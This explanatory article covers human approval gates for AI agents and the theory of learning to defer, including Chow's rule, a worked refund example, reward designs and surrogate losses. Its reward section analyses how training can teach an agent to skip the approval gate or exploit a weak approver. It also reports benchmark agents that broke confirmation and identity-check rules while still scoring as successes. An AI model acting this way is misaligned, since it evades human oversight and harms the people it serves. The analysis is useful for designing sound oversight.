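# Training AI systems to treat human authorization as part of the objective

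## How a human gate changes what an agent is paid for

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks through other software, such as looking up an order, editing a file or sending a payment. Organizations that use agents usually require approval for some actions. They do this with a gate, a point where a proposed action takes effect only if a person, called the approver, allows it. In experiments, a second model may stand in for the approver. The agent's authorization is what the person in charge has allowed it to do, in advance or case by case.

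Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) report in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of the software that developers build around a model, that most production systems have some kind of gate. Some systems pause the agent before every consequential action until a person confirms it. Some let the agent act and show the person the result before anything becomes final. Others interrupt the agent only when there is a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or low confidence. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a method in which fixed rules block dangerous actions and allow harmless ones, and a person reviews the rest. People click "approve" by reflex when they get too many requests, but an agent can do irreversible damage if there are too few.

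Training adjusts an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. A human gate affects this process through the score. Suppose a finished task scores 1 and an unfinished one scores 0. An attempt that the approver stops then scores 0, while an attempt in which the agent skips the gate and finishes scores 1. If the software leaves some way to skip the gate and the agent finds it by chance a few times, training will make skipping a habit, even if nobody intended it.

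### Acting, asking and abstaining

An agent that can choose whether to use the gate has three options. It can act on its own. It can ask, which here means submitting a proposal to the approver and going ahead only if the approver says yes. Or it can abstain, which means declining to answer or act, whether or not anyone else takes over.

Researchers have long studied abstention in classifiers, programs that assign each input to a category. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey this research and describe a classifier that can abstain as having a predictor, which produces an answer for each input, and a rejector, which decides whether to release it. They give two reasons for withholding an answer. The input may be ambiguous, so that even a well-trained predictor cannot determine the right category, or it may be unlike anything in the training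 data.

An agent defers when it hands a decision to a person instead of making it. This is much like abstaining for the agent, which leaves the matter undecided either way, but the two differ in what happens next. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that in work on learning to defer, the fallback is usually a human expert whose performance the researchers model explicitly, whereas a system that abstains may just fall back on an automated default. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a company's agent is fit for deployment, accordingly treats human review as part of the operating policy under test. An abstention can be given a fixed penalty, but the value of a deferral depends on what the person then does, so researchers who train a classifier and its rejector together include the expert's errors in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

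Asking, as used here, is a form of deferring. The agent still drafts the proposal, but the approver makes the final decision on it.

### Chow's rule and calibration

Chow (1957) gave an exact solution for when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to answer. The paper treated the reading of worn or noisy print as a problem in statistical decision theory. The machine has one output channel for each character and one more for rejection. The designer assigns a loss to each consequence of the machine's decisions, and the best machine is the one with the lowest expected loss. Chow returned to the tradeoff between errors and rejections in 1970. In the same year, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated the rule that the machine should reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. That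 threshold depends on the relative losses from an error and a rejection.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let a correct answer cost 0, an error 1 and a rejection c. Call the probability of the likeliest class q. Answering goes wrong with probability 1 − q, so it costs 1 − q on average, while rejecting always costs c. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when 1 − q is greater than c, which is the same as

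q < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule. At c = 0.2, the system answers only when q is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system need not know q exactly, because probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision at this value of c. With two classes, c has to be below 0.5, because a coin toss is wrong half the time and rejecting would otherwise be no better than guessing.

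A trained model only estimates q, and the rule needs that estimate to fall on the correct side of the threshold. A model's confidence is calibrated if the model is right in a share p of the cases where its confidence is p. Hendrickx and colleagues note that Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known. When the confidence scores are estimated from data, they prefer to set the threshold from the system's observed error rates.

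A single threshold also assumes that confidence is equally trustworthy for every kind of input, which good average calibration does not guarantee. Suppose a character-recognition system assigns a confidence of 0.85 to every character in a set that is half typed and half handwritten, and reads 95% of the typed characters and 75% of the handwritten ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is 85%, which matches its confidence. Yet a threshold of 0.8 accepts all the handwritten characters, although Chow's rule would reject them. The remedies Hendrickx and colleagues list are to set separate thresholds for different regions of the input or to recalibrate the scores.

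### A refund agent

Chow's rejection carries a fixed penalty that doesn't depend on anyone's competence. When an agent defers to a human approver instead, the penalty varies with how competent the approver is, as a small example shows.

A shop's agent reads a customer's complaint and proposes a refund. The proposal is right with probability p. A right refund is worth +10 to the shop and a wrong one −40. If the approver blocks a refund, nothing happens, which is worth 0. Each question to the approver costs 2, for the person's time. This amount is the ask cost. The approver passes every right proposal and catches a share d of the wrong ones, so d = 1 describes a perfect approver and d = 0 one who passes everything. The expected values are:

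- Act: 10p − 40(1 − p)
- Ask: 10p − 40(1 − p)(1 − d) − 2
- Abstain: 0

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 40(1 − p)d − 2. Asking therefore beats acting when

40(1 − p)d > 2.

The left side is the expected loss the approver prevents, which is 40 times the chance that the proposal is wrong times the chance that the approver notices. At p = 0.8, acting is worth 8 − 8 = 0, while asking a perfect approver is worth 8 − 2 = 6.

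With a perfect approver, the agent should ask when p < 0.95. This is Chow's rule again, with a threshold of 1 − c, where c is the ratio of the penalty for a question to the penalty for an error (2/40 = 0.05). For an approver with catch rate d, the ratio becomes 0.05/d. Halving the catch rate therefore has the same effect on the choice between acting and asking as doubling the penalty for a question. At d = 0.5, the agent should ask only when p < 0.9.

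Asking must also beat doing nothing. With a perfect approver, it does when p is above 0.2. Below that, too few proposals are approved for their reward to outweigh the penalty for asking. The agent should therefore abstain up to 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.95, and act above 0.95. As the share of errors the approver catches (d) falls, the range where asking is best narrows from both ends, and at d = 0.25 it closes at p = 0.8. If the approver catches a quarter of the errors or fewer, asking is never the best choice.

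LookOut, a Microsoft program from the 1990s, used two thresholds of this kind. Horvitz used it as a test case in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The program read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned each outcome a utility, plotted the expected utility of each option as a straight line against the probability, and found the thresholds where the lines crossed. The thresholds changed with circumstances. For example, the threshold for acting rose when the user was concentrating on other work, because an unwanted calendar window would be more annoying then. Users could also set both thresholds by hand.

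Horvitz's LookOut program asked the person whose wishes were in doubt, so the answer was as reliable as it could be. A shop's approver, by contrast, may know less about a refund than the agent does. A second difference matters more for training. LookOut compared the probability with explicit thresholds to decide when to ask. An agent trained by reinforcement learns when to ask from the reward, so it will learn the right habits only if the reward favors asking in the right cases.

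Miscalibration is harmful here too. An agent that reports 0.97 confidence when its proposals are right 80% of the time will act without asking and earn the shop 0 on average, whereas asking a perfect approver would have earned it 6.

### Four ways to pay the agent

The values above are what refunds are worth to the shop. The reward can be something else. Here are four arrangements, all at p = 0.8:

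| Arrangement | Act without asking | Ask, d = 1 | Ask, d = 0.5 | Ask, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution reward: 10 for any executed refund | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2. Outcome reward: the refund's true value | 0 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| 3. Approval reward: 10 for an approved proposal | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 4. Flat reward: 10 even if the approver blocks | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In each case, asking a question lowers the agent's reward by 2. The outcome reward row also shows the true value to the shop, so readers can check the other rows against it.

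**Execution reward** gives the agent 10 for each completed refund, so acting always earns 10. Asking earns 10 only if the refund goes through, minus 2 for the question. Because asking never earns more than 8, whatever p and d are, the agent never asks. Removing the 2-point penalty would not help, because a perfect approver would still block a fifth of the proposals and leave the agent with 8. The agent also doesn't become more careful when it is less sure. At p = 0.5, it still earns 10 per refund while the shop loses 15.

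A widely used test for customer-service agents, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), comes close to this arrangement. A language model plays the customer while the agent under test handles returns, exchanges and bookings. The retail rules, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, require the agent to list the details and get the customer's explicit yes before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges anything. But the score depends on whether the shop's database ends up in the one correct state and whether the agent's replies contain certain facts. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the rules by issuing a return without confirmation and still get full marks. They accepted this because the check was fast and objective, and because the test was already hard enough, with GPT-4o solving about 61% of the retail tasks.

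The τ-bench score is stricter than execution reward in one respect, since a wrong return gets no reward. But a wrong return scores no worse than no return, so an approver who merely blocks it doesn't improve the agent's score. Confirmation can still raise the score if the customer's answer lets the agent correct its proposal and try again, a possibility the refund example leaves out.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, later trained three Qwen3 models on 165 τ-bench tasks, with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. They dropped the check on what the agent tells the customer because they found it interfered with learning to use the tools. The largest model's score on the retail tasks rose from 47.6% to 72.6%. During training, the models made fewer and fewer calls to the tool that transfers the customer to a human agent. Calls to a calculator and a note-taking tool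 for reasoning also fell. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training reduced reliance on tools that contribute little to completing the task.

That is what one would expect if deferring earns no reward, but it is weak evidence of harm. The retail rules allow a transfer only for requests that the agent cannot handle, so a better agent may make fewer needless transfers. The published curve does not separate needed transfers from needless ones.

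An agent can break rules and still score well. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) rescored τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, using GPT-5 as the judge, and found a violation in between 27% and 78% of the runs that had counted as successes. This figure covers every sort of violation, including false statements about shop policy and invented data, so it doesn't measure how many agents skipped a confirmation. A successor test, τ²-bench, has the same gap in its scoring. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. The most common violation by far, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, was trivial. But in the same study, o4-mini made changes to accounts seven times without the required check of the customer's identity.

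**Outcome reward** gives +10 for a correct refund and −40 for a wrong one. At p = 0.8, acting earns 0 and asking a perfect approver earns 6, so the agent asks, and its reward equals the shop's gain. The thresholds above assume this arrangement.

Outcome reward makes the agent ask only where the approver is useful. If the approver passes everything (d = 0), the value of asking is 10p − 40(1 − p) − 2, which is 2 less than the value of acting at every p. The agent will learn to stop asking, and judged by the reward that is correct. The same happens with a perfect approver when the agent is very sure, since at p = 0.97 acting earns 8.5 and asking earns 7.7. A shop may want a person to decide regardless, because the law requires it or because the money is not the agent's to give. Outcome reward will not ensure this, so the shop would have to add a separate penalty for acting without permission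 or make the gate impossible to skip.

Outcome reward also requires someone to find out whether each executed refund was right. The shop may not learn this for months, if ever.

**Approval reward** is based on the approver's judgment of the action, without waiting for the outcome. It differs from execution reward in one column of the table, where an unasked refund earns 0 instead of 10. This reverses the agent's choice at p = 0.8, so it now always asks. With a perfect approver, its reward for asking equals the true value, 6. With d = 0.5, the approver passes all the right proposals and half the wrong ones, 90% in all, so the agent earns 9 − 2 = 7 while the shop gets 8 − 4 − 2 = 2. As the approver gets worse, the agent earns more and the shop gets less. At d = 0, the agent earns 8 per proposal and the shop loses 2 on average.

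**Flat reward** is meant to remove the motive for getting past the approver. The agent receives 10 whether the approver passes or blocks the proposal, so it gains nothing by avoiding a block. The ask cost remains, so an agent that is able to act alone would still save 2 by doing so. If the designer waives that cost, the agent has no preference between acting and asking. But the reward also no longer depends on p. An agent whose proposals are right one time in ten earns 8 by asking, the same as an agent that is always right, so the reward gives it no reason to propose better. With a perfect approver, the shop loses an average of 1 on each of the bad agent's proposals, because the approver's time costs more than the occasional good refund is worth.

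These calculations hold p and d fixed, but training can shift both. If an agent on approval reward learns which wrong refunds tend to get approved, it effectively lowers d. Starting from d = 0.5, its reward can rise from 7 towards 8 while the shop goes from a gain of 2 to a loss of 2. An agent on outcome reward has no such incentive, but at p = 0.8 it will stop asking for approval altogether if a tired approver's catch rate falls below a quarter. An arrangement that looks right in these calculations may therefore reward something different once the agent has adapted to it and the approver has adapted to the agent.

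## Training a classifier and its deferral rule together

The refund example assumed that we knew the chance that the agent's proposal was right and the approver's skill at catching errors. A real system has to estimate these from data. Researchers have studied this problem longest for classifiers, where it is called learning to defer. Each training case includes the right answer and a human expert's answer. From these cases, the system learns both how to classify and when to defer to the expert. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the framework in 2018, and most later work builds on the form that Mozannar and Sontag gave it in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020).

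An expert in learning to defer decides the case from scratch, while the shop's approver only passes or blocks a proposal. Whether to defer therefore depends on the expert's own chance of being right on that case.

### The system loss and the best rule

Let x be an input, y its correct class and m the expert's answer. The classifier h gives an answer h(x). The rejector r gives 0 if the system should use that answer and 1 if it should defer. Mozannar and Sontag define the loss of the whole system as

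L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. L is the error rate of the classifier and the expert as a team. It corresponds to outcome reward in the refund example, because a wrong final answer is penalized equally whoever gave it, and deferring earns no reward in itself. Replacing the expert's error with a constant c gives the problem that Chow solved.

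The best rule follows from comparing the options for a single input. Let η_k be the probability that class k is correct, given x, and let a be the probability that the expert is right, given x. Answering k is wrong with probability 1 − η_k, so the best answer is the most likely class. Deferring is wrong with probability 1 − a. The system should therefore defer when

a ≥ max η_k.

If each question also costs c, the expert's advantage has to be at least c.

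Even a classifier that makes perfect use of its input can have reason to defer, because the expert may have information it lacks. For example, a radiologist may have the patient's medical records while the classifier has only the X-ray. But a system trained this way will stop deferring to an expert who is less accurate than it is, as with outcome reward in the shop.

Gradient-based training cannot minimize L directly. It changes a network's weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. But L only counts errors, and a slight change of weights usually changes no decision, so L usually stays the same and doesn't show which direction to move. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) notes that minimizing L exactly is NP-hard even in simple settings, which means that nobody knows an efficient general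 algorithm for it. Researchers instead minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function chosen so that lowering it should also lower L.

With a poor surrogate loss, a system can learn never to defer. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss of Madras and colleagues to several classes and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. This loss adds the classifier's loss to the expert's, weighting each by the probability that the rejector assigns to using the classifier or the expert. As the network fitted its training images, the classifier's loss fell to zero while the expert's did not change, so the system learned not to defer on any image, even those on which the expert would have done better.

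### One extra output

Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate needs only a small change to an ordinary classifier. A network for K classes normally has K outputs, and they add one more, for "defer". A softmax function converts the K + 1 scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Call these p_1 to p_K and p_defer. The loss on one training example is

−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer.

When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, which is the usual loss for training a classifier. When the expert was right, the second term also rewards a high deferral output, which competes with the output for the correct class. In use, the system picks the largest output, and if that is p_defer, it sends the case to the expert.

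To find out what this loss teaches, average it over all cases with the same x:

−η_1 log p_1 − … − η_K log p_K − a log p_defer.

The weights η_k sum to 1, so adding the deferral weight a brings the total to 1 + a. An expression of this kind is smallest when the outputs are proportional to their weights, so the minimizer is p_k = η_k / (1 + a) for each class and p_defer = a / (1 + a). Dividing every weight by 1 + a doesn't change which one is largest, so the system defers in exactly the cases where the best rule does.

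Suppose there are three classes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The outputs for a stronger and a weaker expert are:

| Expert's chance of being right | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0.118 | 0.412 | Defer |
| 0.45 | 0.345 | 0.207 | 0.138 | 0.310 | Answer class 1 |

Dividing the deferral output by the sum of the other outputs gives the expert's accuracy. In the first row, 0.412 / 0.588 = 0.7.

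Statisticians call a surrogate consistent if the functions that minimize it also minimize the true loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent, the first such proof for deferral with more than two classes. The guarantee applies to a minimum over all possible functions, which in effect means an unlimited network and unlimited data. It gives little assurance when the classifier is too simple to represent the best rule.

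One of Mozannar and Sontag's tests illustrates the limit. In 200 trials, they generated data in two groups, simulated an expert who followed the best rule for one group, and restricted the system to linear boundaries. For comparison, they trained a classifier and a separate model of the expert's accuracy, and deferred to the expert whenever the second model was more confident than the classifier. The consistent loss only matched this confidence baseline. A variant of the loss that is not consistent beat the baseline by 6.39 percentage points. It drops the first term whenever the expert is right, so the classifier need not learn those cases.

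Later work added a second guarantee, realizable consistency. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) defines a surrogate as realizable-consistent for a family of functions if minimizing the surrogate within the family gives zero error whenever some member of the family makes no errors. Neither guarantee implies the other, but *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) constructs surrogates that have both. An error-free team is rare in practice, so realizable consistency also leaves open the ordinary case, in which the best available system still makes some mistakes.

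### What the first experiments found

Most of Mozannar and Sontag's experts were simulated. On CIFAR-10, the expert was always right on the first k categories and guessed on the rest. The team trained with the new loss was 1.01 points more accurate than the confidence baseline, averaged over k. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the advantage was 1.60 points for experts who knew between 30 and 90 of them. The advantage grew when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, the team trained with the new loss reached 70.12% accuracy and the baseline reached 62.33%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this gap partly to training one network instead of two.

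Another experiment used real human labels from CIFAR10H, a dataset in which about fifty crowdworkers labeled each CIFAR-10 test image. Drawing one of these labels at random for each image gave an "average annotator" who was right 95.22% of the time. The jointly trained system classified 52% of the images itself, got 99.2% of those right, and reached 96.29% overall. The confidence baseline kept 79% and reached 95.09%, slightly less than the annotator alone. So a deferral rule can make a team less accurate than its human member, as this baseline did by keeping too many images on which the annotator was more accurate.

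Overall accuracy can also hide differences in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag ran another test on 24,783 tweets, some of them in African-American English, with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. They compared how often a system wrongly flagged each kind as hateful or offensive. The false-positive rate for tweets in African-American English was higher by 0.226 for the classifier alone and by 0.03 for the expert alone. When the confidence baseline combined the two, the difference was 0.449, about double the classifier's. Their new loss did not reduce this difference significantly.

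### An expert who is right 150% of the time

A model trained with the softmax surrogate can defer the right cases and still misestimate the expert's accuracy. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) examines the formula that recovers this accuracy, p_defer / (1 − p_defer). For a perfect expert, the deferral output is 0.5 at the minimum of the loss, but a trained network can output more than that. An output of 0.6 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which is impossible because accuracy can't exceed 1.

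Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 1 on 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. Even with these values rounded down to 1, the calibration error, which is the average difference between the stated probability and the share of cases in which the expert was right, was 7.58%. In a related test with a useful expert, reading the deferral output itself as the probability gave a calibration error of 37%.

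A poor estimate of the expert's accuracy may not matter if only the decision is needed, since that depends only on the ranking of the outputs. It matters when the deferral rule must also account for the expert's time. For example, a hospital may want to defer only when the radiologist is at least five percentage points more accurate than the model, but it cannot calculate that margin from an estimate of 150%. Overestimating the expert's accuracy also hides risk, because the cases that look safest to hand over include many that the expert will get wrong.

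Verma and Nalisnick's repair is to replace the single softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions, an approach known as one-vs-all. For each class, one output estimates the probability that the class is correct. The last output estimates the probability that the expert is right. Each passes through its own sigmoid, a function that maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. Calling these numbers s_k and s_defer, the loss on one example is

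−log s_y − Σ log(1 − s_k) − log s_defer if the expert was right,

−log s_y − Σ log(1 − s_k) − log(1 − s_defer) if the expert was wrong,

where the sum runs over the incorrect classes. In the three-class example, the minimizer is simply 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the classes and 0.7 for the expert. This loss is also consistent, and on the CIFAR-10 test it lowered the calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01%. The drawback is that the class probabilities come from separate estimates, so in a trained network they need not add up to 1.

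A second test used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions. The expert was again simulated, this time by another neural network that also received information such as the patient's age and sex and classified 74% of the lesions correctly. Verma and Nalisnick measured the distance between the distributions of the expert's predicted and true error, which was 8.02 for one-vs-all and 26.72 for softmax. On skin lesions, galaxy images and hate speech, one-vs-all was about as accurate as the best competing method or more accurate.

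Cao and colleagues proved that the problem affects every consistent loss of this type that is symmetric, meaning that it treats "defer" as one more class, so the softmax is not the cause. Class probabilities must sum to 1, but the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the class probabilities are. A symmetric loss includes both in one total, and undoing this afterwards produces the values above 1. Cao and colleagues' loss keeps the softmax for the classes and adds a bounded estimate for the expert.

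### Using a limited classifier where the human is weak

The confidence baseline is a form of staged training. The developer first trains the classifier to be as accurate as possible on all cases, then trains a rejector. The developer can instead train them jointly on the system loss. Joint training can do better because the classifier doesn't have to be good at cases the expert will handle.

An example adapted from Mozannar and Sontag shows how much joint training can help. Of 100 cases with two possible answers, 60 belong to group A and 40 to group B. The expert is always right on A and guesses on B. The classifier is so simple that it can learn only one group and must guess on the other. Trained alone, it learns A, because A is larger. The classifier and the expert are then both right on A and both guess on B, so the team gets 80 right on average, whatever the rejector does. Trained jointly,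 the classifier learns B and the rejector sends A to the expert, so the team gets all 100 right. The jointly trained classifier would average only 70 right on its own, compared with 80 for the classifier trained alone.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, put limits on this gap for problems with two classes. They measured the capacity of the classifier and the rejector by their VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of functions can label in every possible way. Call these dimensions d_h and d_r. The gap is the error rate after staged training minus the error rate after joint training, for the least favorable data and expert and the most favorable families of functions with those capacities. They proved that

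1 / (d_h + 1) ≤ gap ≤ d_r / d_h.

With a classifier of dimension 9, some combination of data and expert makes staged training at least 10 percentage points worse than joint training, or arbitrarily close to that. With dimension 99, this lower bound on the worst case falls to 1 point. The upper bound also falls as the classifier becomes richer relative to the rejector. A very capable classifier may still need the human, but taking the human into account during its training helps little.

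These are worst cases, so Charusaie and colleagues checked the trend on CIFAR-10. Their simulated expert was perfect on five categories and guessed on the others. They trained small convolutional networks of increasing size both ways, and the advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier grew.

Joint training needs the expert's answer for every training example, but developers often have many cases with known outcomes and only a few that a particular doctor has read. In staged training, the classifier can learn from all of them, and only the rejector depends on the doctor's readings. When Charusaie and colleagues removed most of the expert's labels, staged training performed better than joint training. Training the classifier on all the images first and then continuing jointly helped, but still performed worse than staged training when expert labels were scarcest. The earlier result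 with 2,000 images, where joint training performed better, is consistent with this because every image there came with the expert's answer.

One remedy is to choose which cases the expert labels. Charusaie and colleagues designed a procedure that tracks every model of the expert's mistakes consistent with the labels so far, and requests new labels only where those models make different predictions. The number of expert labels needed to reach an error of ε then grows polynomially in log(1/ε), whereas random selection needs on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/ε). The proof assumes that some model in the family predicts the expert's mistakes perfectly and that some classifier and rejector together make no errors. These assumptions seldom hold for real experts and data.

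The specialized classifier is also risky to use when the expert is unavailable. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) points out that a classifier trained to complement a person may have a high error rate on the cases it normally defers, which can be a large share of all cases. The paper suggests mixing the deferral loss with an ordinary classification loss over all cases, so that the deferred cases still help train the classifier. But the mixed loss no longer has realizable consistency, and the deferral threshold has to be tuned separately on held-out data.

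### How the extra output weakens the classifier

A classifier can also become weaker without any benefit to the team. This problem, called underfitting, first came up when researchers added an ask cost. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work. Narasimhan and colleagues found in 2022 that the cost has the side effect of label smoothing, in which training rewards the classifier for giving some probability to wrong classes.

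The effect follows from Mozannar and Sontag's general loss, which weights each option by the highest cost of any option minus its own cost. Suppose the expert is wrong on an example and asking the expert costs c. Deferring has the highest cost, 1 + c. A wrong class costs 1, so its weight is c, and the correct class has weight 1 + c. With 100 classes and c = 0.05, the weights sum to 6, so the correct class gets 1.05 / 6, or 17.5%, and the 99 wrong classes share the other 82.5%. The correct class still has the largest single share, so the loss remains consistent, but a network learning from limited data can easily confuse it with other classes. Narasimhan and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the deferral rule after training, and a 2024 method removed the smoothing term during training.

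Liu and colleagues found that the same weakness appears without any ask cost when there are several experts. The usual extension of the softmax loss gives each expert a separate deferral output and rewards every expert who was right. Each class's probability is then divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. In the three-class example with six experts who are each right 70% of the time, the divisor is 5.2, and the outputs for the first two classes fall to 0.096 and 0.058. The difference between them shrinks from 0.2 in the original probabilities to less than 0.04, although the best decision is the same as with one expert.

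Liu and colleagues simulated experts on different dog breeds for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the combined error of the classifier and experts from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-vs-all, even though the system was free to ignore the new experts. On MiceBone, a dataset labeled by real annotators, going from two annotators to eight raised the error with the softmax loss from 15.2% to 16.7%.

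Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one expert per example, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. The total is then 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2. With PiCCE and the softmax loss, the ImageNet error stayed between 41% and 42.2% for every number of experts, and the MiceBone error fell from 15.2% to 13.4% as the number of annotators grew.

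Two months later, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) showed that when two experts are right, PiCCE rewards only the one with the higher score, and the softmax pushes the other's score down. A small early lead can then become permanent. In a synthetic test with a specialist who was useful on rare cases, PiCCE never chose the specialist when several experts were right, while the paper's alternative method chose the specialist with probability 0.994.

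That alternative estimates the class probabilities with a softmax and each expert's accuracy with an independent sigmoid, then compares the highest class probability with the highest expert accuracy. Adding an expert therefore has no direct effect on the classifier's part of the loss. With up to 32 redundant simulated experts on CIFAR-10, the team's accuracy stayed near 92%, about one point above the classifier alone. With the loss that Cao and colleagues proposed in 2023, the team's accuracy fell from 86% with 8 experts to 78% with 32. With real annotators from CIFAR10H, the accuracy of the classifier trained with that loss fell from 89% with 5 annotators to 47% with 20. Montreuil and colleagues trace such failures to the loss's estimate of each expert, which still depends on the class scores.

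The separated loss resembles the confidence baseline that Mozannar and Sontag tried to improve on in 2020. It does not directly train the classifier to focus on cases where the expert is weak, so a very small classifier would lose the advantage that Charusaie and colleagues described. Their theorem suggests that this advantage is small for a large classifier, for which accuracy on every case is probably worth more.

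### Fixed classifiers and real radiologists

Many organizations cannot train jointly because the model is too large to retrain or belongs to someone else, but they can still add a rejector to it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives the best rejector for a fixed classifier. This rejector defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the penalty for asking. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with one expert and no penalty for asking, the task reduces to ordinary two-way classification. Cases that the classifier and the expert both get right or both get wrong make no difference, so the rejector only has to learn which of the two was right in the remaining cases. If the model and the doctor differ in this way on 100 of 1,000 cases, only those 100 are useful for training the rejector.

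*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) also proves guarantees for two-stage training. If the loss in each stage has a suitable error bound for ordinary classification, the combined system has an error bound for deferral. Such bounds apply to the family of functions actually in use, unlike consistency in the older sense.

Until recently nobody had tested the two-stage method on medical images with real doctors' readings. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) did so in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, using Collab-CXR, a set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without AI help. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into a single average reader. Across 14 findings, the AI was right 92.0% of the time, the pooled radiologists 91.9%,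 and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%.

Ordinary learning to defer, which chooses between the AI and the unaided radiologists, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that the rejector overfitted the small dataset. When they added a third option, deferring to radiologists who also see the AI's output, the system reached 97.5% while deferring 38% of the decisions. The best rejector was a small network trained with a standard yes-or-no loss. The best version trained with a formal deferral surrogate loss reached 94.4%, but at most about 92% when it also received the images.

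The 97.5% may reflect differences between diseases more than differences between patients. A rejector given only the finding in question, without the image or the AI's output, did just as well. Such a rejector is equivalent to a fixed table that assigns each disease to one of the three options, and a hospital could draw up that table from past error rates without any deferral training. The pooling also removed the differences between individual radiologists, which a rejector in a real hospital would have to learn.

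Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. Ordinary deferral did beat every baseline, with 95.0% on CheXpert and 95.3% on VinDr-CXR, and the version with guidance reached 98.8% and 96.9%. The unaided readings came from real people, but Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI and the effect of its help.

All of these tests are retrospective. The radiologists read the images without knowing that a system had deferred to them, so their accuracy after a real deferral may differ. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. If radiologists respond the same way, a rejector trained on ordinary readings would overestimate the expert's accuracy on the cases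 it defers.

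## When the human expert changes or is overloaded

A trained rejector contains an estimate of how accurate a particular person was when they labeled the training data. That estimate goes out of date as the person gets tired, improves with practice or loses interest. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of a certain kind of X-ray and the classifier is right on 80%. The rejector learns to defer these X-rays to the radiologist, which gains 10 correct decisions per hundred. If the radiologist's accuracy then falls to 70%, the rejector keeps deferring, which loses 10 correct decisions per hundred compared with using the classifier alone and wastes the radiologist's time.

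Retraining on data from both periods doesn't solve the problem. If the radiologist is 90% accurate for half of each day and 70% accurate for the other half, the average is 80%, the same as the classifier's. A rejector that ignores the time of day then gets 80% of cases right whether it defers or not, while one that deferred only during the radiologist's more accurate hours would get 85% right.

### A deferral rule that depends on time

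*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) builds this kind of change into the deferral rule. As evidence that it happens, the paper cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

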